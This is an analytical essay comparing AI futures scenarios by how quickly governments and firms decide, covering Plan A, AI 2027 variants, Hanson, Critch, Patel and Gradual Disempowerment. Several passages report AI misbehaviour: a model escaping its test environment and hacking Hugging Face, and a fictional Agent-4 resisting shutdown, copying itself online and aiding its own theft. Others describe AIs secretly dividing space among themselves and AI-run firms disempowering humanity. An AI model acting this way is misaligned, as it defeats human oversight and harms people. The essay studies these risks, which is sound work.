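Kokotajlo calls the method behind Plan A "scenario scrutiny". The planner writes out, year by year, what carrying out a plan would involve and looks for where it would fail. He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test, or at least reveal problems the planners had missed. His model is military planning. The method helps only planners who are willing to accept an unwelcome answer. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans in a war game put the American fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know they were coming, but the Americans did know.

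Plan A assumes by design that America makes only good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the team behind it thinks they really would. In Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kokotajlo defends recommending what would actually be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. He told 80,000 Hours that everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. For example, the dividend pays foreigners less than Americans because the team expected that outcome, although Kokotajlo would eventually like it to be equal.

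The defence covers what America chooses, but how long America needs to do it is a prediction by Kokotajlo's own rule, and a demanding one. If the six-month halt is to finish in 2029, it must start by the beginning of July, little more than five months after the winner of the 2028 election takes office on 20 January. The plot depends on that date, since superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

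Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises this part of Plan A, in which a frightened president swiftly directs the AI companies, reorganises their data centres and commits the country to a decade of inspections. Friedman argues that a real president would face private owners, a Congress that controls laws and money, courts that hear property claims, states with influence over energy and construction, and a Senate that must consent to formal treaties. He writes, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." He also thinks that a state can be capable at some tasks and not at others. China can direct industry but is poorly suited to independent auditing, while America is closer to the reverse, and Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths. The plan moves from immature verification prototypes to worldwide enforcement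 in about three years.

Friedman is right that alarm does not create an agency, and AI advisers would not supply the legal authority he finds missing. His point about the Senate is weaker, because presidents can make international agreements without its consent. Such agreements are quick to make but fragile. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was one, and as Alexander notes, it barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives its agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, so an agreement made in 2029 has only about an even chance of still working in 2040.

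Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen either. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, while 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in early August, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and had lowered his estimate of the chance of a flat-out race from 30% to 20%.

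Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, so the 2029 deal would come too late in about half of the futures he considered. In November 2026 the team moved its expected date for the intelligence explosion forward to 2027. He wants domestic rules first partly because they begin to help at once, whereas a laboratory might make a breakthrough while diplomats are still talking. He imagines telling China that America has already slowed down and would like to negotiate a matching plan "in the next four weeks". That lag is much shorter than any in his scenario's run-up to the deal, and he gave no precedent for it. The LessWrong reviewer cites the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and is concerned by how long a real nuclear agreement took.

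James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, is more dismissive. He adapts the courtroom maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" to propose that one absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario. He finds the economics especially unconvincing. The maxim seems too strong, since a treaty might take a year to verify whether or not output doubles. But parts of Plan A's politics depend on economic growth. Without it there is no million-dollar dividend, and voters who have lost their jobs have less reason to put up with a ten-year plan. Mowshowitz finds that the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody needs to make sacrifices to delay it. If that is right, present institutions may be quick enough.

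The politics of the late 2030s may be an example of the "human-understandable" world the LessWrong reviewer expected. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, yet in 2040 an American president and a Chinese paramount leader still run day-to-day policy. Offices often outlast parties, but a decade that leaves only 8% of people in work could change a president's role or how often people want to elect one.

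The commenter who said Plan A lacked a government takeover of the AI companies would expect one as early as the 2028 campaign. The commenter argues that when candidates compete to sound tough on AI, the simplest proposal wins, and that seizing the companies is the simplest. The United States has taken drastic action before, when it banned alcohol. A takeover would be the kind of sudden government action that a story built from sensible next steps tends to leave out.

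### Bargaining without a timetable

Plan A depicts no international body after 2029 whose decision speed could be measured. Each country regulates its own AI companies, and all of them can see one another's research. When a government objects to something that another allows, the two argue, threaten and plead until one gives way. Kokotajlo hopes that a more formal process run by experts will develop later.

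*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an essay on LessWrong, calls Plan A half a deal because it leaves a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, to settle which kinds of training are unsafe. Agreements between equals usually limit later bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Two governments able to wreck each other's data centres would want to know what steps come before an attack, and the essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He invited better designs and maintained that even muddling through case by case would improve on the present.

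The missing procedure for settling disputes leaves the most important delay in the 2030s unspecified. A dispute over a dangerous training run might last an afternoon or a year, and no general rule determines whether the run continues in the meantime. The essay adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air. For AI, the warning would come from something closer to a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing, and waiting for them to agree would add to the delay.

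Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator has to meet the company, notice the worrying practice, realise that it is worrying and then try to stop it. Openness speeds up the noticing. If companies publish details of their training as it happens, outsiders can start arguing about a new method straight away, but regulators still take as long to decide what to do about it.

If the deal breaks down, the slow pace ends too. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months, according to a supplement quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. After some years of building under the deal, the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much would make research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times faster. The two months would then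 shrink to about three weeks or six days, respectively.

In Plan A, the two countries prepare their response in advance. Their new data centres contain kill switches that either country can use. America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily move in but the owner would destroy the machines first. This leaves very little to deliberate about in a crisis, which is attractive but also dangerous because, as Friedman points out, valuable, exposed assets tempt people to strike early or act on a false alarm.

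### Competing AIs and a Congress that acts

A January 2026 scenario revisits the world of AI 2027 with two changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. A participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote the scenario with the AI Futures Project team. It also explicitly assumes that the government reacts "somewhat more competently" than in AI 2027, so the government's speed is partly a premise. The table gives the longest lag the dates allow.

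| Trigger | Decision | Longest possible lag | What makes it quick or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2027: a NeuroMorph AI's software change kills four hospital patients | Congress makes companies hand over their models for security tests and votes $1.5 billion for safety research | Two months | Public anger; the bill was already under debate |
| 10 October 2027: a memo on Agent-4's misalignment leaks | The President has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI test each other, then orders Agent-4 shut down | Three weeks | The AIs do months of testing in a week |
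| 5 November 2027: Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online | America threatens sanctions and offers other countries 15% of its AI computing power | 25 days | Urgency |
| 4 December 2027: Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre | The major powers sign an AI arms control treaty | 27 days | Threats of war; the AIs negotiate and advise |
| January 2028: the treaty takes effect | Chips that can run only the treaty's own AI replace most others | About a year | Factories need that long |

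The first row is the most interesting because Congress barely acts in AI 2027, but in this row it passes a law within two months of a disaster. This speed is believable because members had already debated the bill for a long time, so much of the slow work was done. The last row shows a reasoned constraint. Excellent advice can't produce chips, so for the first few months the countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power instead.

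The speed of the President's actions is less well supported. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the scenario mentions neither the company's consent nor a lawsuit. AI 2027 had called such a forced transfer a legal nightmare and had the chief executives agree to it. The treaty again raises Friedman's question about the Senate. Another drawback of its speed is that most of the governments sign without knowing that the AIs have secretly agreed to divide up space among themselves.

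A faster White House response would not have changed much, because China had already stolen Agent-4 when the memo leaked. But OpenBrain's researchers had circulated the memo at the end of September, before the theft in early October, which Agent-4 helped carry out. If the company had shut Agent-4 down within a few days, it might have prevented everything that follows. The story gives no particular reason why it did not.

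The author reports trying two other endings before arriving at one very like the slowdown ending of AI 2027, and could not tell whether the similarity reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. The treaty might equally have broken down. The author wrote the version in which it holds largely because that version was easier to work out, so the governments' orderly behavior may partly reflect that choice.

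### Scenarios made for planning

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios in July 2025, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid take-off. CFG developed them between August 2024 and April 2025 and did not include later events. Its method included morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values and build stories from combinations that fit together. If the strength of government coordination was one of those uncertainties, a slow government is an assumption the planners chose, and the story is not evidence that governments would be slow.

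The plateau scenario does explain why organisations are slow. For anything beyond simple uses such as translation, businesses need extensive customisation, security reviews and staff training before AI helps them much. Investors, worried by geopolitical tension and disappointing returns, stop paying for huge new training facilities. Capable AI advisers could shorten the reviews and some of the training, but the scenario's advisers are not very good, so the explanation is consistent. The dates are too coarse to measure a lag. One heading covers "mid 2025 – early 2026", so two events under it could be a week or more than six months apart.

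*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, leaves British decisions to the departments that use it, so they must also judge how quickly those decisions would be made. Officials who test a policy against a 2030 in which capable AI is widespread may assume, without discussing it, that a consultation will still take twelve weeks.

In both Plan A and the competing-AIs scenario, presidents make the quick decisions and the slow steps involve hardware. Both give little detail on the legal basis for acting quickly. The two planning aids are harder to compare with them, as the table shows.

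| | Plan A | Competing AIs | Centre for Future Generations (plateau) | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommendation | Exploring two changed assumptions | Planning aid | Planning aid |
| Who decides | The American and Chinese leaders, then national regulators | Mostly the White House, with AI help | Businesses and investors | The departments using it |
| Measurable lag | About five months from inauguration to the first halt; none for later disputes | Three weeks to two months | Too few dates | No British decisions |
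| Stated reason for the pace | Yes for AI and society; America's speed is largely assumed | Yes for testing and chips; little for presidential powers | Yes: customisation, reviews, training, funding | Yes, for leaving decisions out |
| Effect of good AI advisers | Less deadlock; human thinking stays slow | Faster tests and talks; chips still take a year | Some steps could shorten | Up to the user |
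| Different speeds for different institutions | Congress does little before the deal; the president moves fast | Congress acts once, the president repeatedly | Adoption is slower than AI development | Up to the user |
| Fit with past practice | Very fast for arms control | Faster still | Familiar, gradual adoption | Nothing to compare |
| Does the plot depend on the timing? | Yes: a deal a year later comes too late | Yes: OpenBrain's delay lets Agent-4 escape | Yes: slow returns help end the boom | No British decision to test |

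## Scenarios in which the decision-makers themselves speed up

In *AI 2027* and Plan A, people make most of the important decisions, and they think at normal human speed. Other writers imagine managers, and sometimes rulers, who make decisions as fast as the technology around them operates, usually because machines have taken over those jobs. Their arguments for this speed vary in quality, and most are stronger for companies than for governments.

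### Minds a thousand times faster

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of "ems", or brain emulations. To make one, engineers scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. The em keeps the original person's skills and habits, but it can be copied or run at a different speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of an em's hardware rises in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. The typical working em is a "kilo-em", which thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person.

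Kilo-ems would get through a four-week argument, like the one over Agent-4, in about 40 minutes. Their economy doubles every few weeks, which Hanson estimates from the time today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and from the trend in past growth rates. Three weeks feels like 57 years to a kilo-em, so em institutions have more thinking time per doubling than human governments have now, when world output takes about 20 years to double. Officials in this scenario speed up even more than the economy does, whereas in AI 2027 the technology speeds up without them.

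Managers are among the faster ems (emulated human minds) because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks, while a slow one can do a smaller number of tasks better. A lecture on the same ideas describes a company of 256 workers in teams of four. If everyone runs at the same speed, the company needs 64 team leaders, 16 managers above them, four above those and a chief executive. One boss running 21 times as fast can replace the top 21 people at about the same hardware cost, and news from a team leader then reaches the top in one step instead of three.

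Physical distance limits how much a company can speed up all its ems, because faster minds have to be closer together to talk naturally. Kilo-ems have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other, since light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. Even faster ems have to crowd into city centres, which is worth paying for only where the work needs it. Hanson expects speeds to clump into levels about eight times apart. A boss one level above a subordinate would wait what feels like eight hours for an hour's work, so em firms still have delays.

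Hanson's account of government is more tentative. Strong central rulers become more feasible because they can run faster than everyone else and put copies of themselves in trusted posts. They can use "safes" to reassure citizens. A copy of the ruler and a copy of a wary citizen go into a sealed space, the ruler's copy explains the secret reasons for a policy, and only a yes or no comes out. Decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would follow from each option, could replace some debate, and auctions could replace much of city planning. But all the copies of one original person form a clan, and shifting coalitions of clans may make lobbying and policy changes expensive.

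Voting has to change too. One vote per em works badly, presumably because anyone could buy votes by running many cheap, slow copies. Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, but this would need intrusive monitoring and give ordinary humans almost no weight. Humans would also struggle to take part, because a 30-day public comment period would last 43 minutes if em officials counted the days as they experienced them. In Hanson's scenario, institutions are fast because ems replace the people who run them and most of the people they serve. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would quickly have to retire, though as a group they would be rich.

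Hanson argues well for the speed of em managers, but is less convincing on why human governments would let an em economy develop. He mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability, but AI has advanced through language models. His points about distance and coordination apply to any mind on a chip, but his reason for keeping recognisable bosses, cities and elections applies only to ems because it depends on their having human minds.

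### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a future in which companies speed up and governments mostly don't. In its main story, the "production web", no single AI seizes power and nobody plans the outcome.

| Step | What companies do | What happens to human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software studies a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations, and recommends decisions | Managers still decide |
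| 2 | Managers let the software run their staff directly, and it replaces some chief executives | Companies that keep human managers fall behind |
| 3 | The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities | They need less and less from anyone else |
| 4 | One of them develops engineering software that can also upgrade the management software | Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers |
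| 5 | They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow | Auditors lose the payment records they rely on |
| 6 | They sell people abundant goods at very low prices | Courts look for harm to consumers and find none; boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them |
| 7 | They defend their facilities and use up farmland, water and oxygen | Governments can't stop them, and humanity dies out |

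Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. In the second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and in the third, some banks automate themselves and keep their customers, but the ending is the same. Competition explains most of the middle column, since a company that takes a week to answer an offer loses the deal to one that answers in a second. A competition authority can take a year to decide without being put out of business.

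In the third version, states compete to attract companies. Regulators demand more regular and detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then loosen their rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to do the same or lose significance. This competition makes companies faster and governments more lenient. Good AI advisers wouldn't remove this constraint, because they might correctly tell a finance minister that strict rules would drive business away.

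Critch is less convincing on why regulators lose track of the facts. Software that can analyse a company's cash flow for its managers could presumably do the same for an auditor, and a machine could read the reports regulators demand. He doesn't consider that an agency might buy such software. Here he assumes that regulators are slow, writing that for the story to work it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". He does endorse a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to produce regulatory solutions, which would put some of the same pressure on regulators as on companies.

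A fourth version gives a day-by-day timeline. On day 1 a company releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build organisations that make deals automatically. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can model human institutions extremely reliably, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. A regulator with a 91-day decision lag, like the invented one that restricted a dangerous model, could not act before day 92, even if it spotted the problem on the day of the release.

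Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the new organisations appear helpful. By the end of the first year, the organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day and their news sites are running stories for everyone about how well things are going. Good advisers could reduce the delay by noticing what the gifts were for.

Critch also describes a "flash war", in which states do speed up. Two hostile countries each build an AI system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The officers formally make the decision, but their orders leave them almost no choice. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. Critch adds that slower wars give peacemakers more chances to step in. His stories suggest that a state's speed depends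 on what its rivals can do to it, which is a better explanation than governments being slow in general.

### A chief executive with unlimited attention

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Patel, a podcaster, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such companies will work. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees and so relies on filtered reports, dashboards and key meetings. Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai doing the jobs of all 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every code change, plan every product's strategy and conduct every negotiation. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn.

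Such a company would need few meetings, which people hold largely to pass on information and get one another's agreement. The copies would share their internal representations directly, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". They would seldom need to seek agreement because they all follow one vision. In a footnote, he questions whether AIs should drop language, since putting something into words forces people to turn a mass of information into an insight, and AIs might benefit from that too.

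Delegation usually carries the risk that an employee wants something different from the company, which economists call a principal-agent problem, or has poor judgement. Patel thinks the principal-agent problem disappears inside the firm, which would remove a major reason for approvals and reviews. But the copies may share goals that differ from the company's. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is in danger because Agent-4's copies work together so well. Patel admits in another footnote that the problem gets worse between the AI managers, who suddenly know everything, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". A sensible board might respond by adding reviews. Max Harms, the MIRI critic of AI 2027, also expected managerial bloat in large organisations of AIs, and Patel does little to rule it out.

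Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, its AI chief executive, which would buy millions of subjective hours of planning. In one illustration, mega-Sundar simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay. It then uses its last five minutes of data-centre time to evaluate 1,000 other strategies.

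Patel leaves out the state, including the real FTC. Large American mergers normally have an initial waiting period of 30 days, so mega-Sundar would have to wait like any other chief executive, however quickly he made his decision. Patel gives more thought to the market. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a company's internal planning needs an outside check, and that profits and losses provide a slower but unbiased one. A company might design a product in an hour and still need months of sales to find out whether anybody wants it. He argues well for both fast communication inside the firm and slow feedback from the market.

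Some evidence suggests that managers' attention is already a bottleneck. Fortune (2026) reported that coaching and mentoring are the first things bosses drop when they supervise 12 people instead of six. In an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, a manager complains that every 30 minutes somebody creates something that needs looking at. Another manager discusses a project with an employee and finds it "already shipped and running the next day". In research by the software company Atlassian, where one of the writers works, 89% of leaders agreed that AI had accelerated work. This evidence is mostly managers' impressions. It supports Patel's point about the limits of human bosses but doesn't show that copied bosses would do better.

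Large companies may struggle to speed up. *The Consensus Bottleneck*, an essay on AI in organisations, describes code that a large company could write and ship in a day but might take months to deploy because so many people have to agree. It predicts that new companies will overtake the old ones by needing less agreement. They might send AI agents to meetings in place of managers, or let individual managers make more decisions alone. The second option doesn't require AI, which suggests that some of the slowness comes from rules companies could already change.

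In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, automating corporate management takes years. The first fully automated corporations appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks, with human boards acting somewhat like managers, and don't do very well. Over the next few years AI takes over the management layers, and many companies end up with a human board and effectively no human managers. This depiction is more careful than one in which every office speeds up at once, because the board remains while decisions shift to AI management.

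### Handing over the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalize this kind of story and extend it to governments. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that give it up. Similarly, a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind its rivals. Governments also have reasons to automate apart from competition, since AI administrators would eventually be cheaper than human ones, wouldn't take bribes or build up independent power, and could "deploy new regulations almost instantly".

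But Kulveit and colleagues also list "governance gaps" among the reasons companies will adopt AI, meaning that regulators may adapt too slowly to keep up. Their chapter on the economy therefore describes a slow state, while their chapter on the state describes one that acts almost instantly. Both could be true if companies automate first and agencies follow years later, or if governments automate their security services long before their labour regulators. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, so the order of events is unclear. They give good reasons for institutions to want speed, but much less reason to think that a particular ministry would achieve it by a particular time.

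Their account of legislatures may matter more for interpreting scenarios. They describe democratic processes that survive formally but mean less, as politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. Such a parliament could keep its committees and schedule while the decisions that affect people are made elsewhere in seconds. A scenario that accurately shows how slowly a legislature votes might therefore still be wrong about who governs.

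This could happen without any single decision causing it. According to a summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, worries about "a thousand small, sensible decisions to hand things over". A log of major decisions and their triggers, like the one for AI 2027, would probably miss all of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. These measurements would test their argument, which so far rests mainly on incentives.

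Kulveit and colleagues think democracy could become faster. Rules that require human oversight might help for a while, but companies will try harder to get round them as the rules cost more. So they also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that can argue for people's interests fast enough to keep up with the competition. *Rapid fire governance*, a proposal for upgrading democracy, claims more boldly that "AI will remove most limitations" of today's leaders and governments. It offers no finished design and proposes to find one through public debate, which still moves at the speed of human conversation.

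In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes gradual scenarios like this one for assuming "a relatively uniform technological rollout". He expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, so it may absorb job losses with less conflict. The Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and what the public hears about it, while the United States has relied on voluntary measures. He thinks AI 2027 may be more realistic in this respect because it follows the rivalry between two countries.

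The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider countries that hold back. They warn that people might then have the least power in the countries with the strongest economies. The disagreement is over whether competition would force the cautious countries to catch up. Jedlička emphasises that early choices become hard to reverse, and cites the 1846 British law that settled a fight between railway companies over track width. A country that wrote human approval into its laws early might keep it for similar reasons, even if this put the country at some disadvantage.

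Jedlička's complaint about feedback is stronger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each handover to AI tends to make the next one easier, and AI-run security forces could prevent a revolt. Jedlička finds it implausible that people would put up so little resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and to the film and television writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". Such reactions can be fast even without AI. For example, if enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals will make it fail.

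A backlash could therefore slow delegation, or make a government act much more suddenly than its usual procedures would suggest. Jedlička also gives no dates, saying only that the processes he describes could take years or decades. He adds that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. If people revolt only once automated companies run the food supply and automated police patrol the streets, they may be too late to regain control of those decisions.

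## Arguments that institutions will stay slow, and replies

Robin Hanson's emulated bosses and Dwarkesh Patel's copied chief executive decide quickly because machines have replaced human decision-makers. Several writers argue that where people still make the decisions, institutions will fall behind AI even if their leaders want to keep up. The causes they give range from the speed of human thought to a 15-day notice rule, and some are much more likely than others to persist after advanced AI arrives.

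### A missile crisis in 31 hours

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make one of the fullest cases that institutions will stay slow in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their thought experiment compresses the century since 1925 into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

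The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If Kennedy's own thoughts had also sped up tenfold, only the dates would have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. In another version of their story, technology therefore advances at its real historical pace, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

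The short waking day is probably the better guide to an intelligence explosion, because faster AI research would bring new problems more often but would not necessarily shorten any particular standoff. The deadlines in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis came from ships and missile crews, and faster research doesn't make ships sail faster. In the compressed century, a nuclear close call happens more than once a year, and the same few leaders must also deal with the end of the colonial empires and the founding of the United Nations.

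Technology would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than drug development, which needs slow experiments. An agency responsible for cybersecurity would then have much more to keep up with than one that approves medicines, so in a scenario, a slow cybersecurity agency would be a greater concern than a slow medical regulator.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that institutions will be far too slow because human brains are slow, schedules are rigid, and institutions learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the FDA's key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine in 2020. It took place almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results, possibly because the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. But that rule can explain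 only about half of the delay. Some of the rest may have been spent on reading and analysis, which an AI adviser could shorten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think institutions have to stay this slow. They recommend that governments remove bureaucratic obstacles to using AI and start designing new institutions before the intelligence explosion, while they can still work at an ordinary pace.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

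An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this comparison to ask what would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AIs that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He lists five limits:

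- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
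- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Only one of these applies directly to institutions, but the others slow governments too. A regulator cannot judge a drug before patients have taken it, and in the competing-AIs scenario the treaty could take full effect only after about a year of chip production.

Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. He sees an "unavoidable constant delay" because each experiment takes a certain amount of time and researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times. More AIs can run more experiments in parallel, but they don't shorten any single chain of experiments.

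Amodei also thinks many of these limits will weaken over time. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help create jurisdictions where clinical trials face less bureaucracy. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about two. If so, people's choices account for about seven of those nine months, even in a field where biology limits how fast much of the work can go.

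Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, arguing that human imperfections and present laws and institutions constrain progress more than Amodei thinks. Amodei has since moved somewhat toward this view. In a January essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give us.

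By June 2026, slow legislation had become Amodei's main subject. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He adds that governments often move slowly for good reason, because they should not use their grave powers hastily.

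Amodei's later essay also gives a cause of delay missing from his 2024 list. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst risks. Good advisers could reduce this uncertainty but not end it. Some of the evidence does not exist until companies have built the technology, so a legislature that sensibly waits for that evidence will start late.

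Amodei wants to remove some fixed steps and add others. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because the rules are based on the assumption that most candidates don't work. He wants the agencies to settle now what would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, rather than start that debate once the simulations are good enough. For powerful AI models, he wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block release, which would deliberately slow companies down.

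### Adoption at human speed

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with how quickly people put AI to use. In a 2025 guide to their ideas in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages between an invention and its effects. Companies develop a model, companies turn it into products, users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

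Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour, which is governed by different factors from the speed of AI progress. To illustrate this in a presentation, Narayanan cited early US figures showing that about 40% of adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of these limits lie outside the AI. A better model does not give an airport a new control system, and they repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. They conclude that society has many chances to intervene, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. If they are right, a slow government has less to keep up with than the scenarios suggest. The argument fits a medical chatbot well but fits *AI 2027* poorly, because in that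 scenario Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside OpenBrain before any customer has used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere near happening. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates the actual increase at 9%, a figure that had been rising. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also warn that companies may keep employing people as researchers after AI can do the job, because of regulation or slow adoption, and that politics could considerably delay deployment. Self-improving AI would therefore weaken the argument that adoption will be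 slow, but wouldn't settle it.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who make institutions change too easily, treating AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has noticed the opposite tendency, to imagine a future with astonishing technology and an unchanged society. *AI 2027* does both, depicting special economic zones that are created instantly and an FDA that remains slow.

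### The arithmetic of fixed steps

A short formula shows how much a slow step matters. F is the time that fixed steps take. A is the time that the remaining work would take without AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. The whole decision then takes

T = F + A/s

Computer engineers use the same relation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

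Suppose an agency needs 30 days to decide whether to suspend a dangerous product. Six of those days are fixed: three for notice to the company, two for officials to read and debate the case, and one for a hearing and vote. The staff spend the other 24 gathering evidence and drafting the order. If AI makes the staff's work 50 times faster, it takes about half a day and the whole decision takes about 6.5 days. Making that work 1,000 times faster would save less than another half-day, and no speedup of it could bring the total below six days.

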